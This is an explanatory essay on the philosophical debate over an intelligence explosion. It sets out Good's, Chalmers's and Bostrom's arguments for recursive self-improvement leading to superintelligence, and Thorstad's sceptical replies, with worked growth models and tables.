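# Philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion, and the sceptical case about sustained growth

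## What is an intelligence explosion, and what kind of growth does it require?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, until machines far exceed human ability. The idea goes back to the 1960s. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later developed it into the best-known arguments that such a process is likely. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, has replied that neither argument succeeds. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. They disagree about whether improvement would then continue fast enough, and for enough rounds, to leave humans far behind.

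### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

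Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out a step that Good left implicit. Suppose humans design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine can design a better machine than any humans can design, and therefore one better than itself, since humans designed it. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

This is a decent argument for one more step, but it doesn't establish how large that step will be, how many more will follow or how long each will take. Good gave a figure only for the first ultraintelligent machine. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

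The omission matters. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 73rd successor is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. Chalmers mentions a way the argument could fail, in which a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this sequence still designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is even 22% more intelligent than the first. The speed of growth also depends on how long each generation takes. Seventy-three generations take less than a year and a half at one week each, but almost a century and a half at two years each.

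Researchers call the repeated process recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for any case in which AI contributes to the design of better AI, whether humans still do nearly all the work or none of it. This includes AI that modifies its own files and AI that builds a new system, whether the gains explode, speed progress up by some multiple, or fizzle out. *Superintelligence 8*, an online guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a narrower usage that covers only the stage where the AI has become the main force improving itself.

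Ord's broad definition of recursive self-improvement has the advantage of leaving open whether an intelligence explosion follows. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have openly said they plan to use their AI models to develop their next ones. That is recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense, whether or not it leads to an explosion.

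### Kinds of growth

To say anything about how far the process goes, one needs a rule connecting present ability to future progress. Let A stand for the ability of AI systems, on whatever scale, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on how large A already is. A common form of the rule is:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

Here k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly current ability feeds back into further progress. When p is 0, ability has no effect on the pace, and A rises by the same amount every year. When p is between 0 and 1, doubling A speeds up progress, but by less than a factor of two. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so A grows exponentially. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and A grows hyperbolically, which means it reaches infinity at a finite date.

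Growth differs greatly depending on p. The table below solves the equation for four values, with k set each time so that the first doubling takes one year.

| p | Kind of growth | Second doubling takes | Thousandfold rise takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 years | 999 years |
| ½ | Between linear and exponential | about 1.4 years | about 74 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 year | about 10 years |
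| 2 | Hyperbolic | 6 months | just under 2 years, with infinity at 2 years |

Discussions of an intelligence explosion often use the word "accelerating", which is ambiguous. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute growth from percentage growth. Going from 1 unit of intelligence to 2 is the same percentage growth as going from 2 to 4, but the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year adds more units than the last, but its percentage rate is constant. In the equation above, as A rises, the percentage rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1. The claim that AI progress is accelerating may therefore be a weak one, since even the curve that takes 74 years to rise a thousandfold accelerates in absolute terms.

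Exponential growth doesn't have to be quick either. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold if it grew at 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. He says this is why most authors who model an intelligence explosion assume faster growth. For instance, a model in Bostrom's 2014 book reaches infinity in eighteen months. Thorstad's examples show that exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion, but not that it always is, because its speed depends on k as well as p. If intelligence doubled every month, it would rise a thousandfold in ten months.

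Super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, does not always reach infinity in finite time. It does under the equation above whenever p is greater than 1, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. Suppose a measure of AI ability, A, grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. The growth would be super-exponential, but A would be finite at every date. Ord reserves the term "singular growth" for curves that reach infinity in finite time, of which the hyperbola is the usual example.

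Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, argues that a model that predicts an infinite value can still describe a process well until some factor it omits takes over. The absurdity of infinite intelligence is therefore a weak objection to such a model, and the debate should be about how far growth would follow the model before it fails.

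The simplest way to put the omitted factor back is to give A a ceiling, K, and multiply the exponential rate by (1 − A/K). This produces logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. While A is at 1% of the ceiling, the curve rises at 99% of the exponential rate, and someone with slightly noisy data could not tell it from a true exponential. At half the ceiling it rises at half the exponential rate, and near the ceiling it barely rises.

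Thorstad warns against extrapolating steep growth, using the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 fitted a hyperbola to the trend and derived an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a good reason not to assume that a steep curve will stay steep, but it doesn't show where the ceiling lies for machine intelligence, which could be a little above the human level or far above it. Ord adds that a hyperbola might fit only a short stretch of time and still cover a rise of many factors of ten.

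### Which claim is in dispute

Most of the philosophical literature uses the word "singularity", which is ambiguous. Sandberg counts nine meanings, ranging from accelerating technological change in general to a horizon beyond which nobody can predict events. The ninth is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few if any people find plausible.

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. This growth will end in a discontinuity in human history, a point at which human destiny rests with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The most important condition is that the growth is sustained, because a burst of hyperbolic growth that ended after one doubling would not be considered a singularity.

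The definition is less precise about the shape of the growth curve. Thorstad says the growth must be prolonged and exponential, or even hyperbolic, and by his distinction exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. The term "intelligence explosion" therefore covers both a machine that takes twenty years to become a thousand times more intelligent and one whose intelligence goes to infinity in eighteen months. An objection might rule out the second case without ruling out the first.

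Chalmers commits to less, using "singularity" in a moderate sense to mean an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything diverges to infinity. This sense falls between a loose one (rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences) and a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity). Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers design still faster computers. Chalmers argues that AI above the human level would lead, within decades, to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

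Chalmers suggests a hundred times human intelligence as a sample figure for the threshold. Reaching that in thirty years takes growth at a constant rate of about 17% a year. Chalmers's conclusion therefore doesn't require hyperbolic growth, but an argument that growth would fade after a few rounds would still undermine it, since even 17% a year has to last for three decades.

Bostrom's version sets a stricter time limit but is less specific about the shape of the growth curve. In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) uses the name "singularity hypothesis" for a scenario in which an easily modifiable "seed AI" makes a smarter version of itself, which does the same in turn, with each cycle faster than the last, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. Bostrom presents this as one type of scenario and also allows for a more gradual transition involving several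 powers. He holds that the arrival of superintelligence would be a pivotal event either way, so disproving the fast scenario would not disprove this broader claim.

Some current writers require even less growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. This could happen even if growth followed a logistic curve and flattened out soon afterwards. Such a compression would still alarm anyone who had to prepare for it, but it falls well short of the strong hypothesis that Thorstad attacks.

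### The case for doubt, and who is making it

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would keep growing in the way the strong hypothesis requires.

- The hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, so the burden is on its defenders to produce correspondingly strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a fixed amount of effort buys less and less progress.
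- A single bottleneck, meaning one component or input that nobody can speed up, is enough to slow the whole process.
- Physical limits, such as the supply of energy and the size of atoms, close off promising routes to improvement.
- Intelligence lags behind computing power, since exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains on tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

These objections affect different parts of the argument. Harder ideas lower the exponent p, and physical limits cap A. A bottleneck can lower p if it is eventually overcome, or cap A if it is not. The lag behind computing power raises the question of what A measures, because a quantity can grow exponentially on one scale and only linearly on another. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the rest of the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't affect the growth curve. Thorstad claims that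 the arguments for an explosion have not overcome these obstacles, not that the obstacles make one physically impossible.

Others had made some of the same points earlier. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) surveys the more than twenty commentaries on Chalmers's paper. Several questioned whether human-level AI is possible. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander raised an objection closer to the present dispute, that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines. The economist Robin Hanson accepted all of Chalmers's premises but based his expectation that human-level AI is near more on long-run economic trends than on Good's recursive argument. He also debated the intelligence explosion at book length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on recursive self-improvement, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

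More recently, economists and forecasters, including Davidson and colleagues, have studied the question with explicit growth models. Not everyone who builds such models expects an intelligence explosion. Ord, whose paper works out the mathematics of the most explosive cases, told Wiblin (2026) in a July interview that recursive self-improvement probably will not cause one.

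## How does Chalmers argue from human-level AI to superintelligence?

Chalmers turned Good's few lines into a formal argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. It uses three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, means one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In outline:

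1. Humans will create AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers calls the premises the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means the total time for all the steps. He made these spans deliberately cautious, and thought it reasonable to read "soon after" as years. In 2010, he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He thought the main obstacle was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

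A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as people or machines not wanting to create more intelligent successors, or stopping others from doing so. Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent an explosion as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

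It is unclear whether resource limits count as defeaters under this definition. A shortage of energy might stop a machine from using an ability it has, or it might mean that the machine never had the ability, and Chalmers allows either reading. The choice affects how strongly Thorstad's objections about energy, factories and capital count against the argument. If such limits are defeaters, they could halt an explosion without falsifying any premise. On either reading, anyone predicting what will happen, and not just what would happen in favourable conditions, has to take them into account.

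Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments about catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) doubt that such defeaters would last, because companies and armies have strong reasons to build better AI before their rivals do. Without a global body to enforce a ban, any reluctance would probably be local and temporary. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI, since that would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

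### Reaching the human level and passing it

The main argument for the equivalence premise is that the brain is a machine and that humans will eventually be able to emulate it, by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation would be AI. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that such a simulation might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this worry aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since machines that act superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can copy. Chalmers answers that an artificial system could use the same processes.

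He also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that the evolution of intelligence may have taken extraordinary luck. Only a species on a planet where intelligence evolved could ask how likely that was, so our own existence is weak evidence that the process is easy. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers accepted that such doubts were serious enough to give evolution a secondary role, and he rested the premise mainly on emulation. These doubts matter little to the dispute over growth, because Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence.

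The extension premise depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, AI+ should follow soon after, more or less by definition, so the substantive claim is that the method will be extendible. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because it creates human-level intelligence but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm and run it for longer. Emulation could still help indirectly, if emulated researchers running on fast hardware found an extendible method.

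Chalmers finds implausible the objection that humans happen to sit at a limit, either the highest intelligence possible or the highest that humans can create. It would be a strange coincidence if they did. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raises a better objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He asks why anyone should expect to improve the learning algorithm soon after reaching AI, when progress on such algorithms has been neither quick nor easy. He distinguishes being good at a task from being good at getting better at it. For example, deep learning got much better at recognising speech without getting any better at improving deep learning.

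This weakens the extension premise less than Walsh supposes, because human engineers can extend the methods themselves and have decades to do it. Walsh himself attributes the gains in deep learning largely to bigger networks and more data, which is one way of extending a method. He also predicted superhuman machines within thirty or forty years. His distinction matters more for the amplification premise, which requires the machines to do the improving. Even there, his example is out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI now say they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

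### The induction behind amplification

Chalmers supports the amplification premise with a proof by mathematical induction, which shows that a claim holds at the first step and that if it holds at any step, it also holds at the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, which may be a human or a machine. Let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as significantly more intelligent than another if its intelligence is greater by at least δ.

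The proof spells out the step that Good left implicit. Its one substantive assumption is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can design something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could design. AI₀ designed AI₁, so AI₁ can design a machine, AI₂, that is more intelligent than AI₁ itself by at least δ. Unless a defeater prevents it, AI₁ will do so, and the same reasoning applies to the creation of AI₃ and every later machine. Since each step adds at least δ, the sequence eventually reaches AI++.

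The number of generations needed to reach AI++ depends on whether δ is a fixed amount or a fixed ratio. Suppose AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀, and AI++ requires a hundred times the intelligence of AI₀. Reaching AI++ takes 990 generations if each adds the same amount as the first, but only 49 if each is 10% more intelligent than the last. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio, on a scale where a hundredfold increase would count as superintelligence. Finding such a scale is a hard problem in itself.

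Chalmers points out that the assumption only has to hold for one type of machine, which must be able to keep designing better machines of the same type for, say, a hundred generations. A gain of about 4.7% per generation would then produce a hundredfold rise.

The induction alone gives no timescale. To argue that AI++ would arrive within decades rather than just eventually, Chalmers adds that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain, so later steps should be quicker than the first. If AI++ takes 49 generations, reaching it in thirty years allows an average of about seven months per generation. In an extreme case he describes, each machine needs two years of its own subjective time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. Measured by an outside clock, the steps take two years, then one year, then six months, and infinitely many of them fit into four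 years. He does not expect this to happen, since the laws of physics would prevent it, and the conclusion about AI++ does not require it.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers calls the assumption behind the induction a proportionality thesis. In his words, increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". Bales and colleagues write this as an equation:

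C = a × I

Here I is the intelligence available, C is the capacity to design intelligent systems, and a is a positive constant. If we measure C by the intelligence of the best machine a system can design, proportionality alone is not enough for an explosion. If a is 1.1, every system can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, but if a is 0.9, every system can only design less intelligent successors, even though C still rises in proportion to I. So an explosion requires that humans can already design something more intelligent than themselves, and that this advantage does not shrink as the designers improve.

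If a stays at 1.1 and every generation takes equally long, growth is exponential. Thorstad therefore lists Chalmers among the minority of authors who model an intelligence explosion as exponential growth rather than something faster.

Chalmers gives a more general version of the argument for the many people who doubt that there is a single property called intelligence that applies to both humans and machines. This version replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that humans can create systems with more G than they have, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is something we care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

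For example, G could be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If humans can write a program that is 10% better at programming than they are, then, because G is self-amplifying, that program can write one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. Programming ability rises a hundredfold within 49 generations. If superhuman reasoning requires a thousandfold rise, that happens within 73 generations, so reasoning could lag far behind programming and still explode. Bales and colleagues offer a more up-to-date pair, with G as the ability to design and train deep-learning systems and H as the ability to do scientific research.

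The systems with the most G do not need much H themselves, as long as they can create systems that have it. Chalmers gives the example of happiness. We have little reason to expect a brilliant designer of machines to be happy, but it might well be able to design happy machines.

This version deals with the objection that intelligence is not one thing, but it gives no new reason to expect an explosion, because calling a capacity self-amplifying already assumes that a proportionality thesis holds for it. The two sides disagree about whether any real capacity fits the definition.

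### How improvement could go on for ever and get nowhere

Chalmers lists three kinds of obstacle: structural obstacles, correlation obstacles, and defeaters, which he calls manifestation obstacles. A correlation obstacle would arise if a self-amplifying capacity had little connection to other capacities. For example, machines might become extremely good at programming without getting better at science or at making peace. He regards the strength of these connections as an open question, but suspects that enough of them hold for any explosion to be interesting.

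Structural obstacles would prevent any interesting capacity from being self-amplifying. There might be an upper limit on intelligence not far above the human level, but it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. Humans might be unable to design anything more intelligent than themselves, though the case for the first two premises suggests otherwise. Or improvement might get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes things worse. Chalmers replies that there are an enormous number of ways to change a design, and that an intelligent designer can also jump to a promising design some distance away.

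Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If the first system is at level 1 and gains halve in every generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its successors are at 1.10, 1.155, 1.184, 1.199 and 1.206. The levels never get past about 1.21, so no number of generations will produce AI++.

But halving is a steep decline, and a gentler one can have a very different result. The table below again starts with a 10% gain and shows the ceiling the sequence approaches, as a multiple of the starting level.

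| Each gain, compared with the one before | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.21 times |
| 10% smaller | 2.65 times |
| 5% smaller | 7 times |
| 2% smaller | about 130 times |
| The same size | none |

So the argument still works if gains diminish, but only if they do so very slowly. If a hundredfold rise is enough for AI++, gains that shrink by 2% each time get there after about 144 generations, which would take thirty years at one generation every two and a half months. Gains that shrink by 5% each time would look almost constant from one generation to the next, yet they stop at seven times the starting level. Thorstad likewise warns that even slightly diminishing returns have a very large effect when they compound over many cycles. The record of research in other fields is therefore important evidence, which needs separate treatment.

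Working faster would not help. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date only if both the gains add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite total. If each gain were half the previous one, machines that completed a million generations in an afternoon would still end up about 21% above where they started.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking gains in a commentary on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ, which requires every step to be at least as large as a fixed minimum. Chalmers is right about the definition, but if real gains shrink below that minimum, the premise that each machine will build a significantly better one is false. Chalmers concedes that one can question the premise in this way.

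Walsh later made the same argument, and observed that most AI systems so far had improved quickly at first and then run into great difficulty. Yampolskiy (2017) argues against Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*, but he too describes an early phase of large improvements followed by fewer and smaller ones. He also agrees that Chalmers's induction assumes the proportionality thesis.

### Turing and the average person

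Chalmers spends only a few sentences on why the thesis might be true. He expects a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence to bring all sorts of breakthroughs, and therefore a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, with an average human. He describes the difference in their design abilities as relatively small but the difference in what they designed as large, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed "nothing of importance".

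Thorstad calls this the observational argument and objects that it relies on a single moment in the history of AI. He does not dispute that the proportionality thesis held at some point in that history, but he denies that it would keep holding through a long series of improvements. The moment Chalmers picked is also unusually favourable, because at the very beginning of computing nobody had used up the easy discoveries, exhausted the resources or run into bottlenecks.

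This objection seems right, and it can be extended. Turing and his average contemporary faced the same unsolved problems, whereas each generation in recursive self-improvement faces the problems the previous one left unsolved. Even if we could measure Turing's advantage precisely, we could not infer from it how much the thirtieth machine could improve on the twenty-ninth. Limiting the thesis to the generations needed for AI++ does not help much, because the 10% case still requires 49 of them and the comparison with Turing concerns only one.

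Thorstad also objects that Chalmers shifts from intelligence to design ability. Chalmers's thesis is that more intelligent systems are better designers, but his example starts with a difference in design ability and ends with a difference in the systems designed. Thorstad thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. This is disputable, but the objection only requires that people of similar intelligence differ greatly in what they can design.

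The obvious reply is to use the general version of the argument and talk about design ability throughout. Thorstad anticipates this. The example would then work only if Turing's small advantage in design ability produced a large difference in the design ability of his machines. It is not obvious that his machines had any design ability, or that his advantage was small. His achievements are a good reason to think it was enormous.

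Proportionality is also a claim about ratios, and the example doesn't include any. Chalmers gives no figure for how much better a designer Turing was, and nobody can say how many times better a computer is than nothing. At most, the comparison suggests that a modest difference in ability can decide whether someone makes a discovery at all. That may well be true, but gains could still shrink with each generation.

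### What a defender can answer

None of this shows that the proportionality thesis is false. A defender can drop the example of Turing, keep the general version, and look for evidence in machines that design machines. If AI systems that are better at AI research produce successors that are better still, by a margin that holds up from one generation to the next, the thesis is true of that capacity for as long as the pattern lasts. That is an empirical question about AI research, and nobody could have made the measurement in 2010.

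Bales and colleagues sympathize with Thorstad's call for more evidence, but they consider the proportionality thesis less outlandish than it looks. A 10% increase in intelligence could lead to a 10% increase in design ability indirectly, for instance by giving human engineers ideas for a different system. The improvement could also take years of trial and error and some luck. Allowing for such slow, indirect routes makes the thesis more plausible but less useful for Chalmers's argument. If each of 49 generations takes three years, AI++ arrives after almost a century and a half, which is still "within centuries" but longer than the decades specified in the amplification premise. Bales and colleagues conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case, and they ask why anyone should think proportionality more likely than diminishing returns.

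Chalmers's generous time spans give his argument a better defence. He needs only a large total rise within decades, so growth could slow considerably along the way. Suppose intelligence grows by 30% a year for ten years, 15% a year for the next ten and 7.5% a year for ten more. Although the growth rate halves each decade, intelligence ends up about 115 times as high as it began. To refute Chalmers, a sceptic has to show that growth would fade early, which is harder than showing that it would not accelerate. But the defender still has to give a reason to expect initial growth of anything like 30% a year.

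Chalmers argues that even if the gains run out, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion. In 2012 he added a third factor, the number of machines. To illustrate, he described a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He suggests that such a being might not be as far above us as we are above mice, but it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

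Walsh answers arguments from speed with an example adapted from the writer Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This works against anyone who thinks speed can replace intelligence, but Chalmers starts with machines already more intelligent than any human, which could do far more with extra speed than a dog could. Falling back on speed does change his conclusion, however, because he stipulated at the outset that speed by itself does not count as intelligence, so very fast AI+ is not AI++. Very fast AI+ may matter just as much in practice, but it would require an enormous increase in speed, since doing five years' work in a second means running about 160 million times faster.

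### The 2012 reply

Of the 26 commentaries on his 2010 paper, Chalmers counted about fifteen that endorsed an intelligence explosion or discussed it sympathetically, and about seven that rejected it outright. Only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail. He called it a "mild disappointment" that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he said the success of his arguments might largely depend on.

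McDermott had raised the possibility of shrinking gains, but most commentators were interested in other questions. Hutter (2012), one of the wholehearted supporters, discussed in *Can Intelligence Explode?* what it would mean for intelligence to explode, how that differs from an explosion of speed, and what bounds intelligence might have.

Chalmers himself added little on the proportionality thesis, and he admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible. He repeated the Turing argument that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. He also argued that the space of possible computations is vast, and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting it. This is a good reason to think that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, but the proportionality thesis concerns how much each generation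 can improve on the last. More relevantly, he expected machines to come up with better methods as they became more intelligent, so that the limits of any one method would not matter much. This is a coherent account of how growth might continue, but he gave no evidence that the new methods would arrive fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

The reply also contains a parody of Good's argument, which a teacher in the audience suggested to Chalmers after a talk at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we teach to be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that this fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the brain's capacity eventually limits what anyone can learn.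 A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that engineers can redesign a machine in ways that teachers cannot redesign a brain. That removes one source of diminishing returns, but designing better machines may still get harder faster than the machines get better at it.

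## Why does Bostrom expect a fast take-off?

Chalmers said little about how hard each new improvement would be to find. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats that difficulty as a separate quantity. Bostrom thinks it would probably take years at most, and perhaps only minutes, to get from a machine with roughly human intelligence to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

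### Effort divided by difficulty

The argument starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a team supplies ten units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes five, the system gains two units of intelligence a month.

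The equation cannot be wrong, because it in effect defines recalcitrance as effort divided by the rate of improvement. Bostrom calls it "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure intelligence and effort. It is useful because it separates two questions that Chalmers's proportionality thesis combines: how much effort there will be, and how hard improvement will be. Even if a machine's design effort doubled every time its intelligence doubled, progress could slow down if recalcitrance rose even faster.

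Recalcitrance often rises, since people tend to make the easiest improvements first, but it can also fall. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the next pieces are harder, and the last ones are easy again because so few places are left.

Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is fairly high on the routes to superintelligence that don't involve advanced machines. A better diet stops helping once people have enough to eat. Parents could select embryos for intelligence, but the children would still take years to grow up. People put a vast amount of work into making organisations more efficient, but humanity's total capacity improves by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

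### Three speeds

Bostrom's take-off begins when a machine matches the intellectual ability of a representative human adult with the information and technology available in a developed country in 2014. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. He distinguishes three cases by how long the take-off lasts.

| Take-off | Duration | What people could do about it |
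|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different policies, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond with existing institutions, but not build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they had already prepared |

These categories are based on how long a take-off lasts, not the shape of the growth curve, so growth slower than exponential can still produce a fast take-off. For example, if the exponent p in the growth equation is ½ and the first doubling takes an hour, intelligence rises a thousandfold in just over three days. Reasons to doubt the sustained acceleration in Thorstad's strong hypothesis are therefore not always reasons to doubt a fast take-off.

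Bostrom admits that a fast or moderate take-off has no precedent "outside myth and religion". He still concludes that the take-off is more likely to be fast or moderate than slow, though he doesn't rule out a slow one. He doesn't say whether he considers fast or moderate more likely.

### Five reasons to expect low recalcitrance

Bostrom argues that recalcitrance may well be low around the human level, and Thorstad counts five reasons for this in the chapter. Thorstad finds the points about brain emulation, content and hardware plausible but thinks Bostrom over-interprets them. He thinks the points about a missing insight and general reasoning are little more than restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen.

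Brain emulation is the clearest case of a sudden drop in difficulty. The first emulation of a human brain would require an enormous engineering project, perhaps with hundreds of scanning machines, but improving it afterwards would be a software problem. Programmers could add neurons to parts of the cortex, look for simpler models of individual neurons, or scan people with other talents. Managers could also experiment with a workforce they can copy, reset and run at different speeds. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but he sees no reason to think they would be powerful and sustained enough to produce superintelligence. This is fair, and Bostrom himself expects recalcitrance to rise again after programmers have removed the worst inefficiencies. The emulation case also has little bearing on today's leading AI systems, which are not brain emulations.

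Bostrom uses "content" to mean what a system knows, as opposed to its core algorithms. He imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a machine. It thinks much faster than a human adult but knows much less, so its overall ability is about human level. Within a few weeks it reads everything in the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent.

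Thorstad replies that the Library of Congress is already part of humanity's collective knowledge, which has improved our abilities only to a limited extent. This reply is weak, because no human has read more than a tiny part of the library, and a single mind that had absorbed all of it might make connections that nobody else has. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, has a better objection. An AI would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level, so this source of improvement would already be used up. Another commenter suggests that less capable systems might be unable to read at all, so the benefit would arrive suddenly, but adds that this would require explaining why the ability to read appears so abruptly. Language models have since developed roughly as the objection predicted, learning from huge amounts of web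 text long before they could rival human experts. Bostrom made his claim only for an AI that reached human level without having digested such material, so it isn't false, but it no longer gives much reason to expect a jump.

More hardware could also speed up the take-off. Once a project has human-level software, it can buy more computers to run more copies, or to run the same program faster. Twice the money buys about twice the computing power, at least until demand pushes up the price. Bostrom calculates that if the program runs on a PC, a million dollars could buy thousands of times more computing power. Custom chips might multiply that by another ten or a hundred.

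Thorstad answers that decades of hardware growth have not made computers astronomically more intelligent, and that many experts expect the growth to slow. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that better chips make each machine more intelligent, but it doesn't address the use of extra hardware to run more copies. A thousand copies of a competent researcher can do far more research than one, even if none of them is any brighter. The more serious weakness in Bostrom's argument is that buying computers gives a single jump, which is large only if the project was using little hardware beforehand. Bostrom concedes that the first human-level AI may come from a large project whose supercomputers would be expensive to multiply. The leading AI companies, which already spend enormous sums on computing, are much closer to this case than to a program running on a PC.

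Bostrom also considers the possibility that human-level AI depends on one missing key insight. When programmers find it, the AI might leap from below the human level to far above it. Thorstad rightly says that this is possible but that Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely. As a commenter in *Superintelligence 6* notes, one could say of any unfinished project that it needs only one key insight. The scenario also does not require recursive self-improvement, since the leap comes from a human discovery. According to a reply posted under *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, appealing to discontinuous leaps avoids the need for sustained growth but abandons the traditional argument for a singularity.

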